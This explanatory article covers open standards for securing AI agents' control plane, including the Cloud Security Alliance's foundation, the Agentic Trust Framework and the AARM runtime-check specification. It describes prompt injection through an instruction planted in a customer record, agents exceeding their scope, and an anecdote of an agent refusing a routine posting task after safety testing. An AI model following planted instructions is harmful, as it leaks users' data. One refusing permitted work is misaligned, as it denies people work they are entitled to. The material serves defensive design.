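# Open Standards for Securing the Control Plane of AI Agents

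## AI agents, the control plane and what a standard can fix

Open standards for the control plane of AI agents are published documents that state how an organisation should identify, limit, check and record what its AI agents do. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A tool call is a request by the agent to an outside system, for example to read a database or send an email. The control plane is the layer that sets and applies the rules for which agents exist, what each may do, and what record each leaves. Since late 2025, industry groups, standards bodies and governments have begun to write shared specifications for this layer, and some have also begun to offer certificates.

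### From text to effect

A language model on its own produces only text. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The software around the model passes it the request and a list of available tools, in this case a sales database and a mail server. The model outputs structured text that names the database and gives a query for July to September. The software reads that text, runs the query and returns the rows to the model. The model then drafts the summary and outputs another structured text with the name of the mail tool, the recipients and the body of the message. The software sends the email. The model selects each step based on the text it has received so far, without a sequence written in advance.

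A tool call is structured text, and it has no effect outside the model until software acts on it. Once the software has sent an email, nobody can reliably recall it. In *The Agentic Control Plane*, a guide from the data-platform vendor Snowflake, tool calls "turn reasoning into action", and the natural place for a check is between the model's output and its execution.

A check is necessary because the agent reads text that its user did not write. A customer record in the sales database might contain an instruction to copy the report to an outside address. This is called prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material that the agent will retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents also leak data with no attacker present, for instance by passing on more than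 the task needs. The sales agent could attach the whole customer table to an email that needed only one page of it.

Ordinary access control catches neither case well. The agent has permission to read sales data and permission to send mail, and the harm comes from combining the two. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing policy engines evaluate each request separately, with no memory of the session. Enforcing a rule such as "an agent that has read confidential figures may not send mail outside the company for the rest of the session" requires that memory.

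Tran and colleagues think a model can't police itself, because a manipulated agent would be guarding against its own manipulation: "the enforcer and the constrained party are the same". They want the rules kept outside the agent, where no planted sentence can rewrite them. Their argument is about design, and they offer their architecture as a reference for further research, not as a finished system.

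### Where the term comes from

The term "control plane" comes from network engineering. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis et al., 2015) gives the standard account. The forwarding plane, usually called the data plane, forwards, drops or changes packets. The control plane decides how devices should treat packets and sends those decisions to the devices, mostly by adjusting their forwarding tables. A separate management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. Cloud engineers adopted the split between control and data planes, using one layer to govern how work runs and another to run it.

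Vendors have applied the networking model of separate planes to agents. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* places each agent in the data plane, where it runs tasks and uses tools, and describes the control plane as a central system that deploys, operates, monitors and governs all the agents. In a network, much of this work would belong to the management plane.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit association that publishes security guidance and runs certification schemes, divides the subject differently. When it launched a foundation for "Securing the Agentic Control Plane" in March 2026, it listed five layers: identity, authorization, orchestration, runtime behaviour and trust assurance. The announcement doesn't define these layers, so the descriptions in the middle column below are based on the sales example.

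| Cloud Security Alliance layer | In the sales example | Nearest capabilities in IBM's list |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and for which manager does it act? | Access control; agent and tool registry |
| Authorization | May it read the sales database and send mail? | Access control; policy enforcement |
| Orchestration | In what order do the query, the summary and the mail run? | Request routing; execution management; state management |
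| Runtime behaviour | Does this mail, to these addresses, stay within the task? | Policy enforcement; telemetry |
| Trust assurance | Can an outsider confirm that the checks work? | No direct match; audit trails come closest |

The last row matters most for standards. IBM describes something that an organisation runs for itself, but assurance requires someone outside the organisation to check it. *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (Reavis, 2026) makes this its central argument: "Trust does not scale unless it can be verified." Reavis is chief executive of the Alliance, whose business includes verification.

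Sources also disagree about whether the control plane is one thing. IBM and Snowflake describe it as a centralised layer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft released for review in mid-2026, describes it as "not a single product, layer, or service" but the sum of control surfaces spread over a ten-layer architecture. An evaluator can test a product in isolation, but control surfaces spread across a company's systems are much harder to test, and the result for one company is weak evidence about another.

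The network analogy has a more basic flaw. IBM's control plane is an intermediary that routes requests and applies policies before actions run, which puts it in the path of the work, where a network has its data plane. Some researchers keep the older sense of the term. In the design by Tran and colleagues, the control plane writes and distributes policy, while "sidecars", small programs that sit beside each agent and intercept its calls, make the runtime decisions. In *Brain API* (2026), the control plane decides on each request and the data plane only carries out the result. Tallam uses "data plane" for one of four places (network, identity, endpoint and data) where existing security tools enforce decisions. In *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (2025), the "Agentic Control Plane" is a layer of a data platform whose agents propose changes to the pipelines, and a separate plane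 handles policy and governance.

A buyer told that a product "is a control plane" does not yet know whether it will block a forbidden email or only publish the rule against it. Standards writers mostly use the term broadly, to cover both setting rules and checking actions. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) assigns the control plane's runtime enforcement to AARM, an open specification for checking agent actions before they take effect.

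### Deciding and enforcing

Zero trust provides a more exact pair of terms, "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point". Zero trust is the security doctrine that a request should not be trusted merely because of where on the network it comes from, and its reference text is *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the software vendor Tetrate's summary of the model, a policy decision point in the control plane decides each access request, and policy enforcement points in the data plane carry out the decision. Within the decision point, a policy engine makes the decision and a policy administrator communicates with the enforcement points. CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture*, a training glossary, describes this as separating the access decision from the access path.

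NIST's model places the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves it to the tool call, between the agent and every tool. In the sales example, the enforcement point holds the mail call and passes it to the decision point with its context: who delegated the task, the type of action, and whether the instruction came from the manager or from something the agent retrieved. If the extra recipient came from a line in a customer record, the decision point rejects the call. If the list includes a board member with an outside address, the call can go to a person for review. The system records the decision either way.

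Some of these questions can be settled by a lookup, such as whether an address is on the leadership list. Others require judgement, such as whether the summary holds too much detail for its readers, and most designs leave that judgement to a model. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) therefore divides the work into stages. It applies explicit rules first, then matches on content and origin, then assesses the meaning of what remains. A last stage settles unresolved cases and those that need review. An outside tester can repeat the lookup and expect the same answer every time. Because the model can misjudge, a standard can require the check but cannot guarantee a correct result.

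None of this improves the model itself. Tallam states explicitly that the architecture governs action and not model behaviour. A check of only authority and destination would approve a summary with the wrong totals if it was being sent to the right people.

The designs differ even in their possible verdicts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has three: allow, deny and human review. Tran and colleagues allow, redact, deny or ask the user for approval. *OpenAgentFlow* allows, denies, rewrites or escalates. Tallam adds six interventions to allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. These four designs all date from 2026, and an auditor reading their logs side by side would have to guess whether "redact" is a kind of "rewrite", or whether a deferred action counts as a denied one in the monthly report. A shared specification can easily settle such questions.

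### How common the incidents are

Press reports often say, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, that 82% of organisations have found unknown agents and 65% have had an agent incident. Both figures come from the Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), an online survey from January 2026 with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. The Alliance discloses in its press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), that Token Security, which sells security for agent identities, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

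The 65% is the share reporting at least one agent-related incident in the previous twelve months. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) defines the 82% more precisely as the share that discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about. "Or workflow" includes a good deal of ordinary automation, and the figure counts agents that have already been discovered, not ones that are still unknown, as the headline suggests.

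Other surveys by the same association give lower rates. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), funded by Zenity, another agent-security vendor, puts the incident figure at 47%, from 445 responses in September and November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance*, commissioned by the security company Anjuna, found that 20% of 340 respondents in financial services reported a known AI-security incident and 21% were unsure. The populations and questions differ, since an "AI agent-related incident" is not the same as a "known AI-security incident". All the numbers are self-reported, and each sponsor sells a remedy. The surveys support the claim that agent incidents are common, but not any particular rate.

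Respondents to the Token survey were also asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, which bears more directly on the control plane. In response, 38% said the action requires human approval, 24% said it requires a log entry, and only 11% said the system blocks it automatically. The unknown agents also limit what any specification can do, because an enforcement point stops only the calls that pass through it. If someone in sales builds an agent from a plugin and a borrowed password, its calls may never pass through one.

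### Why common standards, and what kinds there are

The first argument for common standards is interoperability. IBM describes companies whose agents run on different frameworks under inconsistent rules, and Snowflake describes agents that each have their own logs, access model and tool permissions. If the agent, the gateway and the log store come from three suppliers, they need shared formats for the call, the verdict and the record.

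Buyers also need to compare vendors' claims. Two vendors may both advertise "runtime enforcement" when one holds the mail until a verdict arrives and the other raises an alert after the mail has gone. Auditors need to know in advance what evidence a sound system should produce. The Cloud Security Alliance offers its specifications to enterprises, auditors and regulators as the means "to say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it". The people who make these arguments sell control planes or run certification schemes, but that does not make them wrong. Reavis concedes a drawback, which is that the field moves so fast that any static framework will soon be out of date.

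The word "standard" covers several kinds of document, which bind in different ways. Guidance is advice that companies are free to ignore, such as a recommendation to review agent mail to outside addresses. A specification states what a system must do, whoever builds it. For example, it might require the system to hold every mail call until a decision returns. A conformance test checks that requirement by a fixed procedure, such as submitting a call to an outside address and watching whether any mail leaves. The vendor may run the test itself. Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the applicant that the system or organisation meets the requirements. Law binds without anyone's consent and may cite a standard as one way to comply.

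People often confuse standards with principles or informational documents. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, an account of trial zero-trust installations, describes zero trust as "a set of concepts and principles, not a set of technical specifications", so a vendor can follow it but has no specification to conform to. A document's label can also mislead. The terminology by Haleplidis and colleagues has an RFC number, and Internet standards are published as RFCs, but its front matter lists it as informational and outside the standards track.

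Specifications use a few capitalized words to show how binding each requirement is, and Internet engineers fixed the usual meanings of these words in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a system that omits it does not conform. SHOULD marks something a builder may leave out for a good reason, after weighing the consequences, and the system still conforms. If a specification says that a system MUST record every decision and SHOULD record the reason, two products could both conform even though only one lets people find out why the sales report went to a stranger.

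Who writes the document also matters. The members of a formal standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards organisations, which vote on drafts. This is slow, but governments and procurement offices readily cite the result. In an industry consortium, companies supply most of the money and staff, and the members set the rules, so work can move quickly and large members can steer it. An open-source foundation gives shared code a neutral owner, while the project's maintainers usually settle technical questions. The Linux Foundation is the neutral owner for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect AI applications to tools and data.

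Some of the bodies working on agents fit none of these descriptions. NIST is a government agency that publishes guidance and develops tests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no corporate members or formal votes, and its individual participants decide by rough consensus. The Cloud Security Alliance looks most like a consortium, with corporate members and volunteer authors, but it also writes control requirements and runs the programme under which audit firms certify organisations against them.

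## The Cloud Security Alliance's foundation and the Agentic Trust Framework

On 23 March 2026, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, the Cloud Security Alliance launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate 501(c)(3) non-profit for its work on AI. The foundation's mission for 2026 is "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". It grew out of the Alliance's AI Safety Initiative, which had produced more than 30 white papers, a professional certificate and a catalogue of controls for AI systems. Three days before the launch, Reavis argued on the Alliance's blog that guidance alone was not enough for agents, and that the Alliance had to start operating the systems that make trust possible. In the launch announcement, the Alliance therefore promised working systems, including an audit engine and a live site where agents interact, as well as documents.

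### Six programmes and what they have produced

| Programme | Planned output | Reported progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Observatory | Monitoring of agents in use, risk scores, identifiers for vulnerabilities | Authority to number flaws in the Alliance's own tools |
| Agentic Best Practices | Specifications and guidance on agent identity, permissions and payments | Stewardship of AARM and ATF; papers on the control plane |
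| Education, Credentialing & Awareness | Certificates for executives and security staff; a course for high-school students | A roadmap for 2026–2027 |
| CxOtrust for Agentic AI | Briefings, roundtables and board papers for executives | Two briefings, with over 160 and over 500 attending |
| Global Assurance & Trust | Certification of organisations under the STAR for AI programme | New certification schemes due in 2026 |
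| Future Forward Initiatives | A live test site for agents, a certificate for agents themselves, research on catastrophic risk | First trials of certifying an agent |

The attendance figures come from a progress report that Reavis wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance on 29 April 2026, the day the foundation announced its first milestones. One milestone concerned CVE identifiers, the serial numbers that let vendors, scanners and news reports refer to the same software flaw. The CVE Program had made the Alliance a numbering authority, which allows it to assign these numbers within a stated scope. Reavis wrote that the foundation could now issue them for "AI-specific vulnerabilities", a first for the field. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), describes a narrower initial scope, covering vulnerabilities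 in the Alliance's own software tools. TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* also called the scope narrow. Under its present authority, the Alliance cannot number flaws in other organisations' software, such as a mail connector that lets a planted sentence choose the recipients. The launch plan promised an authority for agentic AI in general, and the Alliance says it is working towards that with existing numbering authorities.

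The press release also announced two "acquisitions". Vanta, a compliance-software company and corporate member of the Alliance, contributed the AARM specification. Josh Woodruff, founder of the consultancy MassiveScale.AI, agreed to transfer stewardship of the Agentic Trust Framework (ATF), a scheme for granting agents more autonomy in stages.

Since then the foundation has mostly published papers. It released a batch on the control plane in June, and its autumn publications include a standard for judging penetration tests carried out by AI systems. In August it added a seventh programme, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, for containing and recovering from damage caused by agents. Companies have begun to announce conformance to AARM, as Airia (2026) did in August for its gateway product.

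### Who pays and who decides

Reavis calls the foundation the "501(c)3 arm" of the Alliance. Its home page, the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation*, describes it in one sentence as both independent and an initiative of the Alliance. The page lists an executive advisory committee drawn from AI laboratories, cloud providers, government and independent experts, and a leadership council of non-profits. It gives no procedure for appointing or removing the foundation's leaders. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council* describes another council, open to corporate members, that provides oversight and strategic guidance. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions who could overrule the management.

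The foundation's money comes partly from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that backs long-term AI safety work and supported the launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) lists it as one of four "Vanguard members", along with the three companies in the title, but gives no sums. All three companies sell security products, and Zscaler said it would bring its "zero trust perspective" to developing the standards. Rubrik is also lead benefactor of the AI Resilience Center, whose subject, recovering data and systems, is close to Rubrik's own business.

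Working groups draft the documents. The Alliance then posts drafts on its website for open peer review until a set date and publishes final versions afterwards. Its review notices don't mention a ballot. The foundation invites companies, auditors, regulators and academics to join as sponsors, members or research collaborators. People can also comment on ATF and propose changes to it on GitHub.

The original authors still lead both specifications. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM* notes that Herman Errico, who chairs the AARM group, works at Vanta, and thanks the company for handing the work to a vendor-neutral community. Woodruff leads ATF, and his firm sells implementation, training and certification for it. Both know their documents best, but both also have a commercial interest in how the requirements develop. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push*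 (2026) noted that the Alliance disclosed no financial terms and did not say whether licensing, governance or contribution rules would change. ATF's Creative Commons licence gives its users some protection, because anyone can copy and adapt the published text with credit, and a company that dislikes the new steward's revisions can keep using the old version.

### Ten layers and two specifications

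The foundation's papers all refer to one reference architecture. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), released on 22 June, divides an agent system into ten layers in three domains. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge. For the sales-report agent, these would be the servers, the language model and the sales data. Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, where the agent chooses its steps and calls the database and the mail server. Layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability, such as the rules about who may receive the report and the record of who received it.

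The Cloud Security Alliance's control plane runs through all ten layers, so its controls include both a limit on which sales records the agent can query and the log of the agent's mail. A draft from the Alliance names an "Agent Owner" who uses these controls to keep authority over the agent from its creation until it is retired. The architecture paper also matches its layers to outside threat lists and to the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of 243 controls. *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the Alliance's method for finding threats from seven layers to ten to match the layers in the architecture paper.

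In this scheme, AARM covers whether an agent may send a particular email, while ATF covers how much the agent may do without asking. The paper that fits AARM into the architecture maps each of the specification's seven components to a control-plane function, a layer and a domain of the Controls Matrix. An auditor could use this mapping to find the component that should satisfy a given control. Its peer review closed on 10 July 2026. In late July the Cloud Security Alliance was still promising a final document, but none seems to have followed. The companion paper on ATF has a release date of 22 June but was still labelled as under peer review late in the summer, so it is safer to treat both papers as drafts.

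A mapping like this can show that the documents fit together, but it doesn't test whether a product built to them stops a harmful email. The Alliance also wrote the architecture, the control catalogue and the mappings, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would divide the subject the same way.

### What the Agentic Trust Framework requires

Woodruff published *The Agentic Trust Framework* (ATF, 2026) on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog seven weeks before the foundation opened. ATF applies the zero-trust rule "never trust, always verify" to the agent itself. No agent gets trust by default because of its purpose or claimed abilities. It has to earn trust through observed conduct, and the monitoring continues afterwards.

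The framework has five elements, each with five requirements. Identity requires the sales agent to have a permanent unique identifier, credentials, a named owner, a declared purpose and a list of its capabilities. Behaviour requires the organisation to log every action, establish what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. Data governance covers what the agent reads and produces, including checks for planted instructions and for personal data in the report. Segmentation lists the resources and actions open to the agent and limits how often it acts and how much a single action can affect. Incident response requires an automatic halt after repeated failures, a manual kill switch that works in under a second, and a way to undo actions where possible.

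Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, says that three of the five elements (behaviour, segmentation and incident response) deal with what happens after prevention fails. To support this emphasis, he cites forthcoming research by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that he says proves no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

ATF has four autonomy levels: Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. The June paper from the Cloud Security Alliance keeps the same number and names. As an Intern, the sales agent may read the database and write a summary, but it cannot send anything. A Junior agent prepares the email and sends it only after a person approves. A Senior agent sends the email itself and tells someone afterwards. A Principal agent runs the reporting within an approved domain and brings only unusual cases to a person.

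ATF's level numbers don't carry over to other schemes, even those on the Alliance's own website. *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026) uses levels from 0 to 5. Its Level 3 agent works autonomously within a domain, which is level 4 in ATF. The Alliance's architecture paper adds a six-level scale for security maturity. A contract that permits "level 3 agents" without naming the scheme could therefore mean different things to buyer and supplier.

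To move up a level, an agent must pass all five gates.

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 weeks at level; availability above 99% | 4 weeks; accuracy above 95%; availability above 99.5% | 8 weeks; accuracy above 99%; availability above 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
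| Business value | Success metrics, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | Also a return-on-investment calculation | As for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | Also root causes analysed and fixes verified | As for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

Demotion is simpler because any significant incident triggers it automatically. Woodruff doesn't define "significant" in either article, explain how it differs from the "critical" incident that blocks a promotion, or specify how many levels the agent drops. Two companies could therefore follow the rule and still treat the same misdirected report differently.

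Evidence that the scheme works is thin. ATF's text describes an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then four as a Junior, with people approving more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The account stops before the agent acts without approval, which is when the risk begins. Woodruff reports that two organisations built implementations within 30 days of publication without being asked. One came from a team at Microsoft, whose toolkit made over 7,000 governance decisions for 11 agents in 11 days, each in under a millisecond. Berlin AI Labs claimed the other and said it had deployed 12 services. So engineers can build from the specification, and at least one implementation is fast, but neither example includes a comparison of incident rates with and without staged autonomy. Organisations can also score themselves with a free 30-question questionnaire,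 which helps them find gaps but doesn't give outsiders independent evidence.

### The sales agent's promotion

Suppose the sales agent now writes a report every working day. It is a Junior agent, so each morning it drafts the email and the manager approves it. The company wants to promote the agent to Senior. ATF lists scheduled report distribution as an example of a Senior agent's work.

After four weeks the manager has seen 20 drafts. ATF requires an acceptance rate above 95%, so the manager must have accepted all 20, since 19 would be exactly 95%. The availability target allows about three hours and twenty minutes of downtime over the four weeks. The security team runs a penetration test, someone calculates how much staff time the reports save, and the two owners and the security team sign. The next morning the agent emails the report to the leadership team, and the manager is notified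 that it was sent.

The performance gate is weaker than it looks because it sets a minimum number of weeks but no minimum number of drafts. If the report were weekly, the agent would need only four approvals, and an agent whose drafts deserve approval 80% of the time would have a 41% chance of getting all four. With 20 drafts, its chance would fall to about 1%. The acceptance rate also depends on the manager reading the drafts, since a manager who approves them unread produces a perfect rate. ATF lists approval fatigue as a main risk at the Junior level.

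The security gate has a more serious gap. It requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, although the agent starts sending mail without prior approval when it becomes a Senior. A penetration test might include instructions planted in a customer record, but the gate doesn't require this.

### Does a good record justify more autonomy?

The case for earned autonomy is reasonable within limits. In a post on what it calls graduated autonomy, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and that read-only access wastes most of their value. A few weeks under supervision will expose ordinary faults, such as reporting the wrong quarter, before they reach the leadership team. If the agent and its work then stay the same, its record is evidence of how it will perform next month.

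ATF's job titles invite a comparison with employees, but agents often change in a way that a newly promoted employee doesn't. A supplier can replace the model inside an agent over a weekend, while the agent keeps its permanent ATF identifier. The company's good record for that agent would then describe behaviour that no longer exists.

An established agent's behaviour can also change. In his April progress report, Reavis described an agent that kept refusing to post to a community platform after the Alliance had put it through repeated adversarial safety tests. It had performed this task routinely for weeks. The agent's output attributed the refusal to the testing, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. This is a single anecdote without a published method, and the failure was harmless. It still raises a problem for ATF, because the last promotion includes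 adversarial testing and, if Reavis is right about the cause, that testing can change the behaviour that qualified the agent for promotion.

ATF's February text has no rule for model updates, so it doesn't require the organisation to repeat the gates or return the agent to a lower level. It addresses updates only indirectly, through monitoring. A changed agent should depart from its usual pattern, trigger an alert and lose autonomy. This may be good enough for a refund that someone can reverse, but it comes too late for the sales report because the email has already gone. The Microsoft team has proposed adding a record of where an agent's model comes from, which could at least let the owner see that the model had changed. Woodruff listed this in April as a proposal, not a requirement.

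ATF handles new tasks better. A Senior agent may take only approved types of action, and a Principal agent stays within an approved domain, so an agent can't start issuing refunds because it has written good sales reports. These limits help less when the new task resembles the old one. Mailing confidential board papers is the same type of action as mailing a sales summary, but the agent's record doesn't show how it handles confidential papers.

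A clean record is even weaker evidence that an agent can withstand attacks, because an attacker chooses when to begin. The sales agent may have behaved well for weeks only because no customer record contained a planted instruction. The periods are short even for detecting ordinary faults. An agent that caused critical incidents at random, on average once every three weeks, would still have about a 7% chance of getting through the eight clean weeks required for Principal.

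Huang gives past conduct a smaller role, as one of six considerations in his framework, and ranks reversibility first. Regulated actions, such as financial transactions and employment decisions, typically need human approval whatever the agent's record. He also recommends setting autonomy separately for each tool, so the sales agent could query the database freely but still need approval for mail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability. On that view, a company can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy indefinitely, and good reports don't oblige the company to raise it.

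The AWS design comes closest to handling updates, because it releases a new version only after that version passes an evaluation. ATF could do something similar by tying an agent's track record to a particular model, set of instructions and set of tools, and requiring new tests when any of them changes. That would make the track record better evidence, but it would not stop the planted instruction in the customer record. A fixed list of permitted recipients, enforced outside the model, would stop it at every level from Intern to Principal.

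## AARM: what a runtime control system must do

A fixed list of permitted recipients protects the sales report only if something checks every email against the list before it is sent. AARM is an open specification for systems that make such checks. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) requires such a system to intercept each action, gather the context of the session, evaluate the action against policy and the user's intent, enforce a decision, and sign a record. It leaves the engineering open, so a buyer can hold different vendors' products to the same requirements.

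The specification is new, and its sponsors describe its maturity differently. Errico (2026) calls it stable in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management*, the version 1.0 text on the project's website. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, which had just taken over AARM, called it a work in progress and warned against overstating its maturity.

### Why check the action

Errico concludes that a security design must treat the model and the software around it as potentially compromised. Besides the danger of planted instructions, he points out that a model's output is partly random and that nobody can reliably tell from outside why it took a particular action.

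An action is easier to inspect because a request to send an email names a tool, an operation and some parameters, all of which an ordinary program can read. Errico also expects the point between request and tool to stay the same while models, prompts and agent frameworks change, because an email has to go through a mail server no matter what produced it.

AARM represents an action as *a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*), for the tool, the operation, the parameters, the identities behind the request, the session context and the time. When an agent sends an email, the first three parts describe the email. Most of the difficulty in AARM comes from the context. An email of customer data to a partner firm may be a leak or exactly what the user asked for, and its parameters could be identical in both cases.

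Five properties of agent actions motivate the design. Many actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, more than a person can review. Risk is compositional, because individually permitted actions can add up to a breach. The orchestration (the model, its prompts and the surrounding code) is untrusted, for the reasons above. Finally, companies often give agents broader permissions than the task needs, so a small error can do a lot of damage (privilege amplification).

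Pierce (2026), in *Observations on AARM v0.1*, a long comment on the project's GitHub forum, accepts these properties but disputes what follows from them. He argues that people are unpredictable too, and that a database administrator can delete a production database. Companies respond by restricting what the administrator can reach, not by installing software that guesses the administrator's intentions. In his view, tight permissions should be the main defence, with rate limits to address speed and rules about sequences of actions to address compositional risk.

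He has a point about priorities. Errico himself writes that "even perfect contextual prevention fails if the agent's execution identity is too powerful", yet AARM requires contextual checks and only recommends minimal permissions (R9, one of three optional requirements). If the sales agent's mail account could reach only company addresses, nobody would need a rule about outside recipients. An agent that answers customers' emails can't be restricted this way, so it has to rely more on contextual checks.

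### Four classes of action

AARM sorts actions by how much the system has to know before it can decide.

| Class | Policy on its own | Session context | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Hard limit | Ignored | Deny | Deleting the production sales database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allows | Conflicts with the request | Deny | Mailing customer data to a partner when the user wanted a report for leadership |
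| Context-dependent allow | Denies | Matches the request | Ask a person, or allow | Deleting test records after the user asked for a clean-up |
| Context-dependent defer | Allows or denies | Missing or contradictory | Suspend | Mailing the report before the list of leadership members has loaded |

Ordinary actions need none of this. If policy allows a query and nothing in the session raises a concern, the query runs.

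The system is designed to block forbidden actions regardless of context, even if an urgent message claims that the chief executive wants the database deleted. Context-dependent allow is the class that needs the most care, because there the context loosens a rule. Some of this context comes from tool results, which Errico classes as untrusted, so loosening a rule is only as safe as the information used to justify it. AARM lets the system ask a person in these cases, which is the better choice for a destructive action.

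### The path through seven components

Suppose Alice, the manager in the sales example, has asked for the third-quarter report. When the agent tries to send the email, the action mediation layer intercepts the request and converts it to a standard form, so the same rule can apply to any mail tool. The context accumulator supplies the session's history: Alice's request, the queries so far, and the sensitivity of the data they returned. The policy engine compares the action and its history with the company's rules and decides how to handle the request.

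Two components handle requests that can't proceed immediately. The approval service sends a request to a person and waits for an answer. The deferral service holds a request while the system looks for missing information. Afterwards, the receipt generator signs a record of the action, the decision and the outcome, and the telemetry exporter sends the event to the company's security monitoring. If the email goes out, the system adds the mail server's reply to the session context and uses it in the next decision.

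Errico assumes that these components, the signing keys and the people who write the policies are all secure. He acknowledges that an attacker who took over the AARM system would undermine every guarantee it gives.

### R1 to R3: interception, context and policy

R1 requires the system to intercept an action before execution and be able to block it. A denied or deferred email must have no effect on the mail server. The system must not have a "fail-open" mode, in which actions proceed unchecked when the checker fails. An evaluator can test the basic requirement by writing a deny rule, submitting a matching email, and confirming that no email is sent and a denial receipt appears.

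The paper isn't fully consistent about failing closed. In its description of one architecture, failing open is a configurable option and failing closed is only recommended. R1 is the binding text and requires failing closed, so a system configured to fail open would not conform. The drawback of this rule is that an outage in the checker stops every agent that depends on it.

Some limits also depend on what an action returns. For example, nobody can know for certain before a query runs that it will return a million rows. *SARC* (2026), a separate design for governing agents, therefore adds a monitor that can interrupt an action midway and an auditor that inspects the result before the next step. AARM handles results more indirectly, through the context that R2 requires.

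Under R2, the system must accumulate context over a session. Errico writes this as *C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}, where *C*ₙ is the context after the *n*th action, *a*ₙ is the action, *o*ₙ is its output, and *δ*ₙ is the set of signals derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data. The system must also keep the user's original request when it is available. Sensitivity can come from labels on the data, from pattern detection (such as a search for text formatted like a phone number), or from rules that assign a level to a tool or operation. If none of these determines the sensitivity, the system must assign the data the most sensitive level the company has configured.

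That default is safe but probably annoying. If nobody has labelled the sales tables, every query to them counts as a read of top-secret data, and a rule against outside email after sensitive reads will block all outside email for the rest of the session. Staff could fix this by labelling their data carefully, but they could also quickly label everything "internal", which would stop the rule from protecting data that is actually sensitive.

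R3 requires policy evaluation "with intent alignment", meaning the system must judge an action partly by whether it fits what the user asked for. Each policy has a condition, a decision and a priority, and may have a function that modifies the action. One of Errico's sample policies, with priority 100, denies an email if the recipient is outside the company and the session already contains personal data. His rule against deleting databases has priority 1,000, so it would take precedence in any conflict. Companies can write these rules in an existing policy language if it lets rules refer to the session as well as the action.

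R3 also fixes three conditions under which the system must defer an action:

- A rule refers to a context field that nothing has filled in yet.
- Two or more applicable policies have the same priority and give conflicting decisions.
- The system uses a confidence score, and the score falls below the company's threshold.

The sample policy on outside email satisfies Pierce's demand for fixed rules because it gives the same answer every time, regardless of what Alice asked for. His own proposed rule, which denies outside connections after a recent read of sensitive data, is nearly the same. So the two men disagree less about everyday cases than their arguments suggest. They disagree about cases where a system must interpret Alice's words, and R3 doesn't define how to do that.

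*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a separate conformance profile for high-risk actions, builds on several research systems for blocking actions, including FORGE, whose rules take an agent's history into account. This undercuts Errico's claim in February that no existing system could block actions using both fixed policy and accumulated context. AARM's more lasting contribution is its attempt to turn such mechanisms into a checklist for products.

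### R4: five decisions on one report

R4 requires the system to support five decisions: ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER. The sales report can produce all of them.

The agent first queries the sales database for July to September. Alice has permission to read these figures, the query fits her request, and the session contains nothing suspicious, so the system allows the query to run unchanged and adds the result to the context.

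Now suppose the agent has also queried the customer table and asks to email the results to an address at a partner firm. Alice has permission to read the table and to email partners. However, the session contains personal data and the recipient is outside the company, so the sample policy applies and the system denies the action, sending none of the email.

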